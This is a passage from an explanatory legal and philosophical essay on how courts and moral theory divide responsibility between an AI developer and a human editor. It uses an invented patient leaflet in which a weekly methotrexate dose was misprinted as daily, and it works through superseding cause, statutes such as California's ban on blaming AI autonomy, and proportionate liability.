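# Who answers for harm when an AI drafts and a person edits: dividing legal and moral responsibility

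## How an edited AI draft causes harm, and the terms for dividing responsibility

People use AI models to draft things such as letters, advertisements, code and instructions. A person then edits the AI draft (what the model produced before anyone changed it) and releases the result, which sometimes hurts someone. Usually, two parties might have to pay compensation. The developer is the company that built the model and supplies it, and the editor is the person or firm that changed the AI draft and released the result. "Artifact" is a neutral word for the finished text, image, code or design that does the harm. Some cases also involve a deployer, a business that uses a developer's model in its own service or decisions, such as a bank with a customer chatbot.

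Dividing the loss is a question for tort law, under which an injured person can claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury, and dividing the blame is a question for moral philosophy. Neither question has a settled answer. In the United States, the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers is ordinary negligence, or liability for carelessness, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, sets out how existing law would apply in England. The taskforce, an industry-led group, published the statement in July 2026, but it does not bind any court, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out. Very few AI liability cases have reached the courts,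 according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a member of the taskforce's expert group. Most of the debate is therefore about what judges would or should do.

### The leaflet case

An invented example helps compare the possible rules. A small health publisher asks a model to write a patient leaflet about a medicine taken once a week. The AI draft gives the weekly dose as a daily one and tells patients to check with a pharmacist. The publisher, acting as editor, revises the prose for readability, deletes the line about the pharmacist, and publishes the leaflet without looking up the dose. A patient follows the leaflet and suffers a $1,000,000 injury.

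The error is realistic. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis and other autoimmune diseases take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. In *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020), the UK medicines regulator counted 11 reports of serious poisoning from accidental daily dosing between January 2006 and July 2020. It traced such errors to every stage of treatment, including communication with patients. *A decade of Australian methotrexate dosing errors* lists 22 deaths linked with the drug in coroners' records from 2000 to 2014, including seven with documented mistaken daily dosing. None of these reports attributes the error to an AI draft.

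Suppose a court assigns 30% of the fault to the developer and 70% to the editor. Lawyers call these percentages fault shares, and here they come to $300,000 and $700,000. But the editor has only $100,000, and so is judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too lightly insured to pay what a court awards. Nobody can collect the other $600,000 from the editor under any rule. Much of the disagreement among lawyers is about who should bear that loss.

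A liability rule also affects how people behave before anyone gets hurt, so the example needs to include the cost of taking care. Suppose the developer can take care by testing the model on dosing questions and fixing its errors, for $350 a job. The editor can take care by checking the dose against the official product information, for $150 a job. The expected injury cost in the table is the chance of injury multiplied by $1,000,000.

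| Who takes care | Chance of injury per job | Expected injury cost | Cost of care | Total cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.01% | $100 | $500 | $600 |
| Developer only | 0.04% | $400 | $350 | $750 |
| Editor only | 0.06% | $600 | $150 | $750 |
| Neither | 0.10% | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

The total cost is lowest when both the developer and the editor take care. If the editor is already careful, the developer's $350 still removes $500 of expected injury. If the developer is already careful, the editor's $150 removes $300. So neither can fairly say that the other's care makes its own a waste of money. These figures are made up, and $350 a job is steep for a general-purpose model, whose developer could spread the cost of testing over millions of jobs. But some injuries remain even when both parties do everything right, at a rate of one in 10,000 jobs in this example.

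### Five kinds of edit

"Edited by a human" covers several quite different acts, and they matter differently to the question of who should pay.

The simplest way an edited draft causes harm is by **passing a flaw on**. The wrong dose was in the AI draft and is still in the leaflet. The editor did not create the error but was at fault for missing it.

**Polishing around a flaw** means improving everything in a draft except the dangerous part. This is often innocent, but it removes the clumsiness that might have put readers on guard. A smooth leaflet from a health publisher looks as though someone competent has checked it. If readers trust polished text more, which is a reasonable guess, the publisher's editing has made the wrong dose more believable.

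**Removing a safeguard** is worse, because it takes away somebody else's chance to catch the mistake. How much worse depends on how many patients would have asked the pharmacist. The UK regulator evidently thinks such prompts do some good, since its measures for methotrexate included warnings on the packaging, a card for patients to carry, and advice that dispensers should remind patients of the schedule.

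**Adding a new flaw** means introducing an error that the draft did not contain. Suppose the AI draft correctly gave the dose as weekly, and the publisher typed "daily" while rewriting the sentence. The leaflet would not exist without the draft, but that is a weak reason to make the model's developer pay.

Finally, an editor may **deliberately turn a harmless draft to harm**, for example by changing the dose in an accurate leaflet to poison people. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) recounts the taskforce's comparison of such misuse with knife crime. A knife manufacturer presumably knows that some buyers will stab people, but it is not generally liable for a stabbing because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. An AI developer would probably be in the same position, except where the AI was obviously dangerous and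 lacked suitable safeguards, or where the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable.

The publisher in the leaflet case did three of these five things in one sitting: it passed the dose on, polished the text around it and removed the safeguard. A court that says "70%" uses one number for all three. That mixture makes the case hard. Few people would want the developer to pay for the harm the poisoner caused, or to be excused entirely if the publisher had printed the draft unchanged.

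### What the patient has to prove

Whittaker notes that AI companies mostly settle who pays for what by contract. The patient signed no contract with the developer or the publisher, so the patient's main route is a negligence claim. California's general rule is typical. A bill analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee restates it as making every person responsible for an injury that their "want of ordinary care or skill" causes someone else. The patient must prove all five parts of a negligence claim against each defendant separately.

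**Duty** is the obligation to take reasonable care for the person who got hurt. A publisher of dosing instructions owes it to the patients who will follow them, but whether the developer does is more open to argument. According to Whittaker's summary of the taskforce's reading of English law, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application, but the developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. The developer's liability could therefore depend heavily on whether the publisher used a product built for medical leaflets or an all-purpose chatbot. The patient's physical injury helps the claim, because American negligence law, as Ramakrishnan explains, protects people against purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow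 circumstances.

**Breach** means falling short of that care. The publisher fell short by not looking up the dose, and the developer fell short if reasonable testing would have shown that its model confused weekly with daily doses. The publisher's failure is easy to prove, but the developer's is harder because the developer holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that when a model's behavior clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, courts should let a jury infer carelessness from that behavior alone. A tenfold error in a medical dose might well qualify, and writing "daily" for "weekly" is a sevenfold error, which is nearly as serious.

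Under the test for **but-for cause**, a person is liable only if the loss would not have happened without what that person did or failed to do. The patient would not have been harmed if the draft had given the correct dose or if the publisher had checked the product information, so both parties meet the test. Because each is a but-for cause of the whole injury, the test can show that both belong in the case but can't divide responsibility between them, for example 30/70.

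It is harder to show that deleting the line caused the harm, because nobody knows whether this patient would have gone to the pharmacist. In some cases like this, English courts may instead ask whether a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage or, under an exception named after the *Fairchild* case, materially increased the risk of it.

**Scope of liability** limits how far responsibility extends, since almost any act has endless consequences. Courts ask whether the harm was of a foreseeable kind, and whether some later act was a superseding cause, meaning one that legally ends the earlier wrongdoer's liability. An overdose is a foreseeable result of a wrong dose, so the developer's best argument here is that the publisher's later work was a superseding cause.

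**Damages** are money paid to make up for a loss. The leaflet patient did nothing careless and can claim the full $1,000,000, but a patient who had ignored a clear warning on the packet might get less. If neither defendant was careless, as in the one job in 10,000 that goes wrong despite everyone's care, the patient gets no damages for negligence and bears the loss. The taskforce, as quoted by Freshfields, says that "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

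### Why the patient cannot sue the AI

The model produced the wrong dose, but it is not a defendant because only a legal person can owe a duty or pay a debt. Human beings and companies are legal persons, and AI systems are not. The taskforce started from this rule and concluded that no one can be vicariously liable for a model. Vicarious liability often makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits, so it requires an employee who committed a wrong. If a human employee of the publisher used the model carelessly, though, the publisher is liable for that employee in the usual way.

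Several American states have written the point into statute. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Tony Rost lists laws against AI personhood in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with an act that excludes AI from the definition of "person" in the state code, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. An Ohio bill would bar AI systems from owning property or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's summary for the legislature, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). Rost thinks such laws are premature because they settle the question permanently while the science of AI consciousness is still developing, but also reports the worry behind them, that companies will shift responsibility for their accidents onto the software.

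California has addressed that worry by statute. The section printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. "Modified" here refers to changing the AI, so a publisher who only rewrites a draft has "used" it. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. In the leaflet case, the developer and the publisher may therefore each argue that the other was at fault, but not that the AI acted autonomously.

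Another objection to AI defendants is practical, since a model has no money. A legislature could change that by making AI systems legal persons with their own assets, and Argentina's government has proposed something close to it. Its bill would allow companies run by AI agents, with or without human shareholders. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that even the most autonomous version requires a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The plan was still a bill in late September, when critics in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it a recipe for impunity.

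The economics partly support the critics. In an abstract that appears in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026), Claudio Zucca points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners could split their business among many of them and keep hardly any money in each. A patient who won against such an entity would be no better off than one who won against a publisher with $100,000, and quite possibly worse off.

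### Liability is not the same as blame

Legal liability is an obligation to pay that a court will enforce. Moral blame is a judgment about how someone behaved and what resentment, apology or guilt fits that behavior. They often go together, but either can occur without the other. An employer who pays under vicarious liability may have done nothing wrong. Conversely, a second publisher might produce the same careless leaflet, but this time the patient happens to mention the dose to a nurse before taking anything. That publisher owes nothing, though its conduct seems no better than the first publisher's.

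Damages also differ from blame. An insurer can pay the publisher's damages but cannot take over its guilt. The fault shares have to add up to 100% because they divide one sum of $1,000,000, but it is far from obvious that blame has a fixed total.

We also cannot settle the law by settling the morality first. Ramakrishnan holds that ideas of justice between the injurer and the injured lie at the core of tort law, but finds both legal doctrine and ordinary moral thought "deeply torn" over when justice calls for liability only for fault and when it calls for liability without fault.

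### Five legal views

On one view, the publisher alone should answer for the leaflet because it rewrote the draft, had the last chance to check it and decided to publish. On another, each party should pay in proportion to its fault, $300,000 from the developer and $700,000 from the publisher, with neither covering the other's share. Others would let the patient collect the whole $1,000,000 from either party and leave that party to recover what it can from the other. Supporters of strict liability want the developer to pay for harm caused by its model's errors, whether or not anyone can prove it was careless. Some want the law to protect developers once a user has taken over the work, so that companies can supply general-purpose tools without paying for decisions they do not control.

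## The view that the editor's act ends the developer's liability

On the first view, the publisher owes the patient the whole $1,000,000 and the developer owes nothing. The developer never saw the leaflet and could not have stopped it from going to print, whereas the publisher could have looked up the dose for $150. The doctrine of superseding cause can produce this result, because if the publisher's act was a superseding cause, the developer is not liable, however careless it was.

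### A free act as a new beginning

The best-known philosophical defense of the idea is in H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). Hart and Honoré asked how ordinary people, and judges relying on common sense, pick out one of an event's countless conditions as its cause. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into some bracken and starts a small fire. As it is dying out, a second man deliberately pours petrol on it, and the forest burns down. Most people would say that the second man burned the forest down, although he needed the first man's fire. If an ordinary breeze had revived the flames instead, they would blame the man with the cigarette. Hart and Honoré argue that we trace harm back through natural events but stop at a free, deliberate and informed human act that aims at the harm.

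People do seem to think this way. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers compared the theory with recent experimental psychology and found good support for its two main principles, about abnormal events and about human choice. The principle about choice also shows the publisher some respect, because it treats the publisher as an adult who made a decision. Tracing the injury past the publisher to the developer treats that decision as if it were a natural event.

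Hart and Honoré's principle requires the later act to be informed. The publisher chose freely to publish, but it did not know that the dose was wrong and did not want to poison anyone. It is more like a park ranger who walks past the smoking bracken, assumes it is out and goes home than like the man with the petrol. So the principle frees the developer when a poisoner alters a leaflet on purpose, but it does not clearly do so when a publisher is careless. The publisher could easily have informed itself, but that shows only that it was careless, which nobody disputes.

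The philosopher Joel Feinberg doubted that free choice was the right test. In his essay "Causing Voluntary Actions", he argued that the more predictable a person's act is, voluntary or not, the less it breaks the causal link between earlier conduct and the harm. How often editors skip checks is an empirical question, but few people would be surprised if a busy publisher failed to look up a plausible-looking dose.

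### The argument from the case law

Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, defend special treatment for later wrongdoers on legal grounds. Suppose a carmaker carelessly builds a car that stalls on a railway crossing. In one version, a train driver in a foul mood has plenty of time to stop but runs the car over on purpose. In another, a sinkhole swallows it. Under the approach they criticize, the carmaker escapes liability in both versions because nobody could have foreseen what happened. They object that this reasoning leaves out the idea that the death was the train driver's doing.

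Proponents of this view cite a long list of court decisions. American courts have generally refused to hold a bank liable for lending money to a bad driver who then bought a car. They have also rejected claims against phone makers over distracted drivers. "It is the driver's responsibility to drive with due care," as one Indiana court put it. When someone leaves the keys in a car and a thief runs over a pedestrian with it, about twice as many states bar a claim against the owner as allow one.

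A developer's lawyer could cite this list, but most of the things on it worked properly. The phone made calls and the loan paid for a car, and the harm came from bad driving. The AI draft contained a wrong dose before the publisher touched it, which makes the developer more like the maker of a phone that catches fire. Goldberg and Zipursky also don't think that a later wrong always frees the earlier wrongdoer from liability. They accept that courts hold background wrongdoers liable on a limited set of grounds, and they disagree with people who would remove the limits.

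### The tests that courts apply

American judges often quote the Restatements of Torts, the American Law Institute's non-binding summaries of the law, and take much of their vocabulary on this question from them. Sections 440 to 449 of the Second Restatement (1965) cover superseding causes. Under section 440, a superseding cause frees the first wrongdoer from liability even if their carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm. Section 442 lists factors for deciding whether a later act is a superseding cause, including whether it caused a different kind of harm, whether it looks extraordinary in hindsight, whether it arose independently of the situation the first wrongdoer created, and how blameworthy it was.

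The later sections sort the cases by what the third person did:

- **Careless acts (section 447).** These do not supersede if the first wrongdoer should have realized that someone might act that way, or if a reasonable person would not find the act highly extraordinary.
- **Deliberate wrongs and crimes (section 448).** These usually do supersede, unless the first wrongdoer should have realized that they were likely.
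- **The very hazard (section 449).** If the likelihood of the later act is what made the first person careless, the act does not supersede, even if it was a crime.

The Third Restatement mostly replaces this with a single question. Under section 34, a careless person is liable only for harm that results from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". A court lists the dangers that made the conduct careless and checks whether the injury is one of them. H2O's *Proximate Cause*, a chapter in an online law casebook, describes the two Restatements as reaching much the same conclusions in different words.

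Connecticut has largely given up the doctrine of superseding cause for later acts that were merely careless. The Connecticut Supreme Court explained why in *Snell v. Norwalk Yellow Cab, Inc.* (2019). Under the state's old rules, an injured person could collect full damages from a defendant who was only slightly at fault, and that defendant could recover nothing from the others. Superseding cause gave courts a way to release such defendants from liability. In the 1980s the legislature limited each careless defendant to its own percentage of the damages, and in 2003 the court decided that the doctrine no longer served a useful purpose between careless parties.

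In *Snell*, by contrast, a taxi driver left the keys in the ignition in a high-crime area, and two teenagers who had been drinking and smoking marijuana stole the cab and hit a woman on the sidewalk. Under Connecticut's statute, a jury cannot divide damages between a careless party and a reckless one, so the court kept the doctrine of superseding cause for reckless acts. Even then, the careless party stays liable if the type of harm was within the risk it created. If the leaflet's publisher had noticed that "daily" looked wrong and published it anyway, a Connecticut developer could raise the defense, but it would probably fail because an overdose is the type of harm to expect from a wrong dose.

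The history of superseding cause counts against this view. Courts used the doctrine partly because they had to make a minor wrongdoer pay either all of the damages or none. That reason no longer applies where a court can assign the developer a share of the liability, such as 30%.

English courts ask a looser question, whether a *novus actus interveniens* (a new intervening act) broke the chain of causation. They consider how foreseeable, voluntary and unreasonable the later act was, and a careless act can be enough. In *Knightley v Johns* (1982), a driver carelessly overturned his car in a one-way tunnel. The police inspector in charge forgot to close the tunnel, then had a constable ride back through it against the traffic, and a car hit him. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector's errors had broken the chain, so the driver was not liable for the constable's injuries. A developer therefore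 has a better chance in England than in Connecticut of escaping liability because an editor was careless.

### Why foreseeable carelessness rarely supersedes

The New York Court of Appeals' *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp* (1980) is a standard American example. Felix was installing a gas main under a street in Mount Vernon and had protected the excavation from oncoming traffic with a single wooden barricade. A driver with epilepsy who had neglected to take his medication had a seizure, crashed through the barricade and hit a worker, Harold Derdiarian. The car also hit a kettle of 400-degree liquid enamel, which splashed over Derdiarian and set him alight, though he survived. Felix argued that this was a freak accident and entirely the driver's fault.

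The court disagreed. A hole in the road needs a proper barrier because drivers sometimes end up in it, so a driver's carelessness could not excuse the lack of one. Nobody could have predicted the seizure or the kettle, but liability required only that the general risk be foreseeable. The jury had assigned 55% of the liability to Felix, 35% to the driver and 10% to the utility company that hired Felix.

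The court contrasted an earlier case in which a company rented out a car with a faulty trunk lid. The customer stopped to fix the lid, and another driver ran into him. The rental company was not liable because the fault had only put the customer where the other car hit him, and being hit by a car is not what makes a faulty trunk lid dangerous.

The leaflet case is much closer to the excavation case. Supplying a model that confuses weekly and daily doses is careless mainly because somebody will use the dose without checking it. If every editor checked every dose, the flaw would waste a little time and hurt no one. The publisher's failure to check is therefore the risk the developer should have guarded against, and the developer can't escape liability by pointing to it.

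Courts are also less willing to treat a missed correction as a new cause than to treat a fresh mistake as one. Section 452 of the Second Restatement states the general rule that a third person's failure to prevent harm is not a superseding cause. In *Knightley*, Lord Justice Stephenson likewise thought that positive acts break the chain of causation more easily than inaction. This makes sense because a missed correction leaves an existing danger in place rather than creating a new one, so it does little to excuse an earlier person who could also have prevented the injury.

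The developer's best argument may be the exception in Section 452, under which the duty to prevent the harm sometimes shifts entirely to the third person, because of the passage of time or for some other reason. Suppose the publisher had promised the developer in writing that a pharmacist would check every dose, and the developer had supplied a cheap drafting tool on that understanding. A court might then say that checking doses had become the publisher's job alone. An instruction in the terms of service to verify important information is much weaker support for this argument, since the developer knows that many people will never read it.

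Under a building case quoted in the New York Appellate Digest, a builder may rely on the plans it has contracted to follow, unless they are so obviously defective that an ordinary builder would see the danger. The publisher can draw only a weak defense from this comparison, because it had no contract to follow the AI draft and could have changed any word.

### The tests applied to the five kinds of edit

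The view is strongest when the editor deliberately makes a harmless draft harmful. A poisoner who changes the dose in an accurate leaflet acts freely, knows what will happen and wants it to happen, so the case meets every condition of Hart and Honoré's principle. Section 448 supports the same conclusion. The developer would hardly need the doctrine, though, because supplying an accurate draft is not careless. Cases are harder when the model creates an obvious opportunity for the crime.

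The developer should also escape liability when the editor **adds a new flaw**. If the draft correctly gave the dose as weekly and the publisher typed "daily", no weakness in the model caused the patient's injury, even if the developer had neglected to test the model on doses. The draft only gave the publisher something to mistype, just as the faulty trunk only put the customer on the road. In a later case about a wheelchair, the New York Court of Appeals dismissed an injury claim because a third party had supplied an ill-fitting replacement. The court treated this as an independent event that did not flow from the original negligence.

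When the editor passes a flaw on, *Derdiarian* and section 452 both support the patient's claim against the developer. It changes little if the editor polishes the prose around the flaw. People use drafting tools to get drafts they can polish, so a developer can hardly call polishing extraordinary. If the smoother prose made the wrong dose more believable, that is a reason to assign the publisher a larger share of fault, but the model still wrote the dose that injured the patient.

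**Removing a safeguard** is the hardest of the five to decide. Deleting the line about the pharmacist was a positive act, and it took away a check that might have saved the patient. But editors often cut sentences that look like boilerplate, and the wrong dose was still what harmed the patient. The answer could be different if the draft had contained a note to the editor, "confirm this dose before publishing", and the publisher had deleted it without confirming anything. The publisher would then have known that the dose was unverified, and would have been much closer to the informed actor Hart and Honoré had in mind.

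On the facts of the leaflet case, an American court would probably not find a superseding cause. A firmer prediction isn't possible, because juries usually decide these questions and the legal terms give them little guidance. *Proximate Cause Explained*, an essay in experimental jurisprudence, describes an old case in which a shop owner stayed liable although four other people had acted between the sale and the injury. The court explained that the owner's "active force" had not yet "come to rest". As the essay points out, it is hard to see how anyone could use that as a test.

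### Products altered after sale

American product law gives manufacturers a separate defense when someone substantially alters a product after it leaves their control. This defense can protect them more than superseding cause does. The leading New York case is the Court of Appeals' decision in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). Reed-Prentice made a plastic-molding machine with a safety gate that kept hands away from the moving parts. The factory that bought it cut a hole in the gate to suit its production process, and a young worker's hand went through the hole and was crushed. There was evidence that Reed-Prentice knew about the practice.

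The manufacturer still won. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable for an alteration that destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". It reasoned that a manufacturer must design a safe product but can't be expected to police what every owner does with it. A developer would want to make the same argument about the deleted pharmacist line.

Borrowing them raises two difficulties. First, American courts have not settled whether to treat an AI draft as a product. Second, the AI draft was dangerous when supplied, unlike the molding machine, which was safe when sold because its gate would have kept the worker's hand out. Even if the publisher had left the draft alone, the pharmacist line would have protected only the patients who asked, and the others would have taken the wrong dose.

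The same court later narrowed the defense. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and a teenage employee lost his hand. The court held that a manufacturer protected against a claim of bad design may still be liable for failing to warn people about the danger of using the machine without its guard. A developer that knows its users delete safety lines could face a similar claim. (The EU has its own rules on substantial modification, which belong to the law of strict liability.)

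### The English taskforce on misuse and autonomy

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement gives developers some comfort, though mostly on points that come before the question of whether the chain of causation was broken. Its comparison with a knife manufacturer concerns bad actors, and the leaflet's publisher is not one. The taskforce's view of general-purpose models helps the developer more. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports its reasoning that such models have an extremely wide range of uses, so an injured person may find it difficult to show that a particular use was foreseeable. A developer that owed the patient no duty wins regardless of what the publisher did. The taskforce also thought that a company that builds an application may be more likely to have taken on a duty if it has already released updates to address risks of harm. This is awkward because it could count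 against companies that fix problems.

The foreseeability point seems weak for a leaflet about medicines. Asking a chatbot about medicines is hardly an obscure use, even if nobody could list every use in advance. A developer that had tested or advertised its model for health questions would struggle to call the publisher's request unforeseeable.

The taskforce leans toward liability, however, when harm comes from an AI's autonomous behavior. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable when an AI acts autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much depends on what the system can do and how much supervision somebody exercised or should have exercised. Freshfields explains that autonomous acts are closer in substance to human decisions than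 ordinary malfunctions are, which might suggest that they break the chain of causation. But the patient might then have nobody to sue. APIL, an association of injury lawyers, had warned in response to the draft statement against treating an AI system's learning of new behavior as an intervening act.

A tool that writes a leaflet and then waits for a person to publish it is not very autonomous, and the publisher plainly should have supervised it. So the statement probably leaves the publisher more exposed to liability than the developer here, but this does not mean the developer pays nothing. When the user of an AI system is harmed, the taskforce would treat a failure "to intervene when errors first emerged" as contributory negligence, which reduces the damages but never eliminates them. It would be odd if a publisher's failure to correct an error ended the claim of a patient who did nothing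 wrong, when a user who failed to correct one keeps part of their own claim.

Reviewing a draft can also add to the reviewer's own liability. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that, in defamation, people who manually review an AI's output before publication are more likely to count as its publishers. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that someone who simply passes on information as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. These rules concern false statements rather than overdoses. They support the view's claim that editors take on responsibility, but they do not show that developers lose theirs.

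### Editorial responsibility in the EU AI Act

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act rests on a similar idea. A business that publishes text it generated or manipulated with AI to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it used AI. The duty does not apply if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A leaflet about a medicine may well count as informing the public on such matters. If so, a publisher that reviewed the leaflet and took editorial responsibility for it would not have to disclose the use of AI.

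Someone who holds the first view could argue that European law already accepts a responsible editor in place of an AI label, because readers who know whom to hold responsible for the final text do not need to know who or what drafted it. That is a reasonable argument about labels, but Article 50(4) is not a rule about compensation, and it does not release the model's developer from anything. The leaflet's publisher exercised editorial control over every sentence and still didn't check the dose. If that control is enough for the exemption, the patient can also receive a leaflet that has no AI label and that nobody has competently checked.

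### Blaming the AI instead

A defendant can also claim that the AI, rather than the editor, was the intervening cause. On this account, neither the developer nor the publisher should pay, because nobody chose what the model did. Air Canada made a similar argument after its website chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline described the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees.

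California's ban on defendants blaming an AI's autonomy for harm began as AB 316, a bill by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell. The bill was a precaution, as the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that no defendant was known to have succeeded with the defense. The final Assembly vote was 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and the law took effect on January 1, 2026.

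The only organized opposition on record came from TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce. They feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence that someone else was at fault, but they did not defend the argument itself. To clarify the point, the Senate amended the bill in September 2025, adding the exceptions for other defenses and evidence that appear in California Civil Code section 1714.46. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

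California's law barring developers from arguing that a model acted on its own may turn out to be very narrow. A developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. That can be nearly the same argument, and courts will have to distinguish the two. A developer can also argue that the publisher's decision to print an unchecked dose was a superseding cause that ended the developer's liability, because that argument blames a person rather than the machine.

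### What the patient collects

If a court accepts that argument in the leaflet case, the developer pays nothing and the publisher owes the full $1,000,000. This publisher has $100,000, so the patient collects that and bears the other $900,000 of the loss. A large and well-insured publisher would have compensated the patient fully, and the patient might not have cared that the developer paid nothing.

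## The view that each party should pay in proportion to its fault

The doctrine of superseding cause either releases the developer completely or leaves it in the case. Dividing fault by percentage allows a result in between, such as the 30/70 split in the leaflet case. Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, the developer's $300,000 and the publisher's $700,000 are separate debts. The patient cannot collect any of the publisher's $700,000 from the developer, even if the publisher has no money.

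The moral argument is that people should pay for their own wrongs and no one else's. The developer supplied a model that confused weekly and daily doses, but the developer did not skip the dose check, delete the line about the pharmacist or send the leaflet to print. On this view, the developer should pay something for its own carelessness, but charging it $1,000,000 would make it pay for the publisher's carelessness too.

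### How shares replaced all-or-nothing rules

Courts once refused to split a loss between two careless people. In *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), an English case that American courts followed, a man left a pole across part of a road, and a rider going too fast at dusk hit it. The rider got nothing, because with ordinary care he would have seen the pole. Under this rule, known as contributory negligence, a claimant who was 5% to blame lost the whole claim.

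Vandall's *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000) describes early Pennsylvania law, under which a careless claimant recovered nothing but an innocent one could collect the entire judgment from any one of several wrongdoers. Because only blameless claimants could win, it seemed fair to let them collect from whichever wrongdoer had money.

Comparative fault replaced this arrangement with one that reduces a careless claimant's damages by the claimant's percentage of fault instead of barring the claim. Britain adopted comparative fault by statute in 1945, and most American states followed in the 1970s and 1980s. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still apply the old bar in most negligence cases. Barker, in *Apportionment in Private Law*, describes a fairly rapid move from all-or-nothing civil liability to shared liability.

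Suppose the leaflet patient had ignored a clear warning on the packet, and a jury assigned 20% of the fault to the patient, 24% to the developer and 56% to the publisher. The patient would bear $200,000 of the $1 million loss and could claim $240,000 from the developer and $560,000 from the publisher. Under the old bar, the patient would get nothing. Most American states still bar claimants whose own share of the fault reaches or passes half.

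Once juries were assigning claimants a percentage of the fault, defendants argued that their own percentages should limit what they owed. Their favorite example was a Florida case, *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987). A woman was driving a miniature car at Walt Disney World when her fiancé rammed it from behind. A jury put her damages at $75,000 and assigned 14% of the fault to her, 85% to her fiancé and 1% to Disney. The Florida Supreme Court held Disney liable for everything except the woman's own 14%. Disney had to pay her $64,500, although its share of the fault was worth $750 and hers was 14 times as large. The court left any change in the rule to the legislature, which abolished it for most negligence cases in 2006.

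AI developers have good reason to worry about that case. A large developer will often be the richest party in a lawsuit over an edited draft, and it has millions of users it has never met. If a 1% share of the fault were enough to make it pay all the damages, it would in effect be insuring every careless editor who used its model. The developer in the leaflet case has a weaker objection to paying in full, though, because its share is 30% and the patient did nothing wrong.

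### How a court would set the percentages

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* has a volume on apportioning liability. Its reporters, William Powers and Michael Green, drafted it in response to the near-universal adoption of comparative liability. Section 8 lists two factors for setting each party's percentage. The first is the nature of the conduct that created the risk, including whether the person knew about the risk, was indifferent to it or meant to cause harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the injury.

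The official commentary explains these factors in more detail. A jury can consider how unreasonable the conduct was, along with the person's abilities and circumstances. On causation, it can consider how remote the conduct was from the injury, when each party acted, and whether the injury matches the risk that made the conduct careless. The commentary does not list a defendant's wealth among these considerations.

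In the leaflet case, a jury could start by comparing the cost of each party's precautions with the harm they would have prevented. If neither party is careful, the expected injury cost is $1,000 a job. Testing by the developer would have cost $350 and cut that by $600, and a check by the publisher would have cost $150 and cut it by $400. Each therefore passed up a net saving of $250. On those figures alone, a jury might split the fault equally, so it would need other reasons to assign the publisher 70%. The publisher deleted the line about the pharmacist, acted last, and knew that patients would follow this leaflet, while the developer knew only that some users would ask about some medicines.

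Other facts could change these shares. If users had already complained to the developer that its model mixed up weekly and daily doses, the developer would have known about the risk while the publisher did not. The developer's share should then rise, perhaps well past half. A publisher that noticed the odd dose and printed it anyway should bear more than 70%.

Dividing responsibility by fault is more useful than a yes-or-no test for the edits that were hardest to resolve under superseding cause. A jury can add to the publisher's share for polishing the prose or deleting a safeguard without deciding whether either edit "broke the chain". But section 8 applies only to people whom the court has already found legally responsible. When the publisher types a wrong dose into a correct draft, the developer is not liable and gets no percentage. Courts therefore still need the rules on duty and scope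 of liability before dividing responsibility.

Section 8 also contains no formula, so two sensible juries could follow it faithfully and assign the same developer shares of 20% and 45%. Experiments with jurors and attempts to calculate shares from causal models help determine whether this makes the percentages arbitrary.

### Colorado's statute

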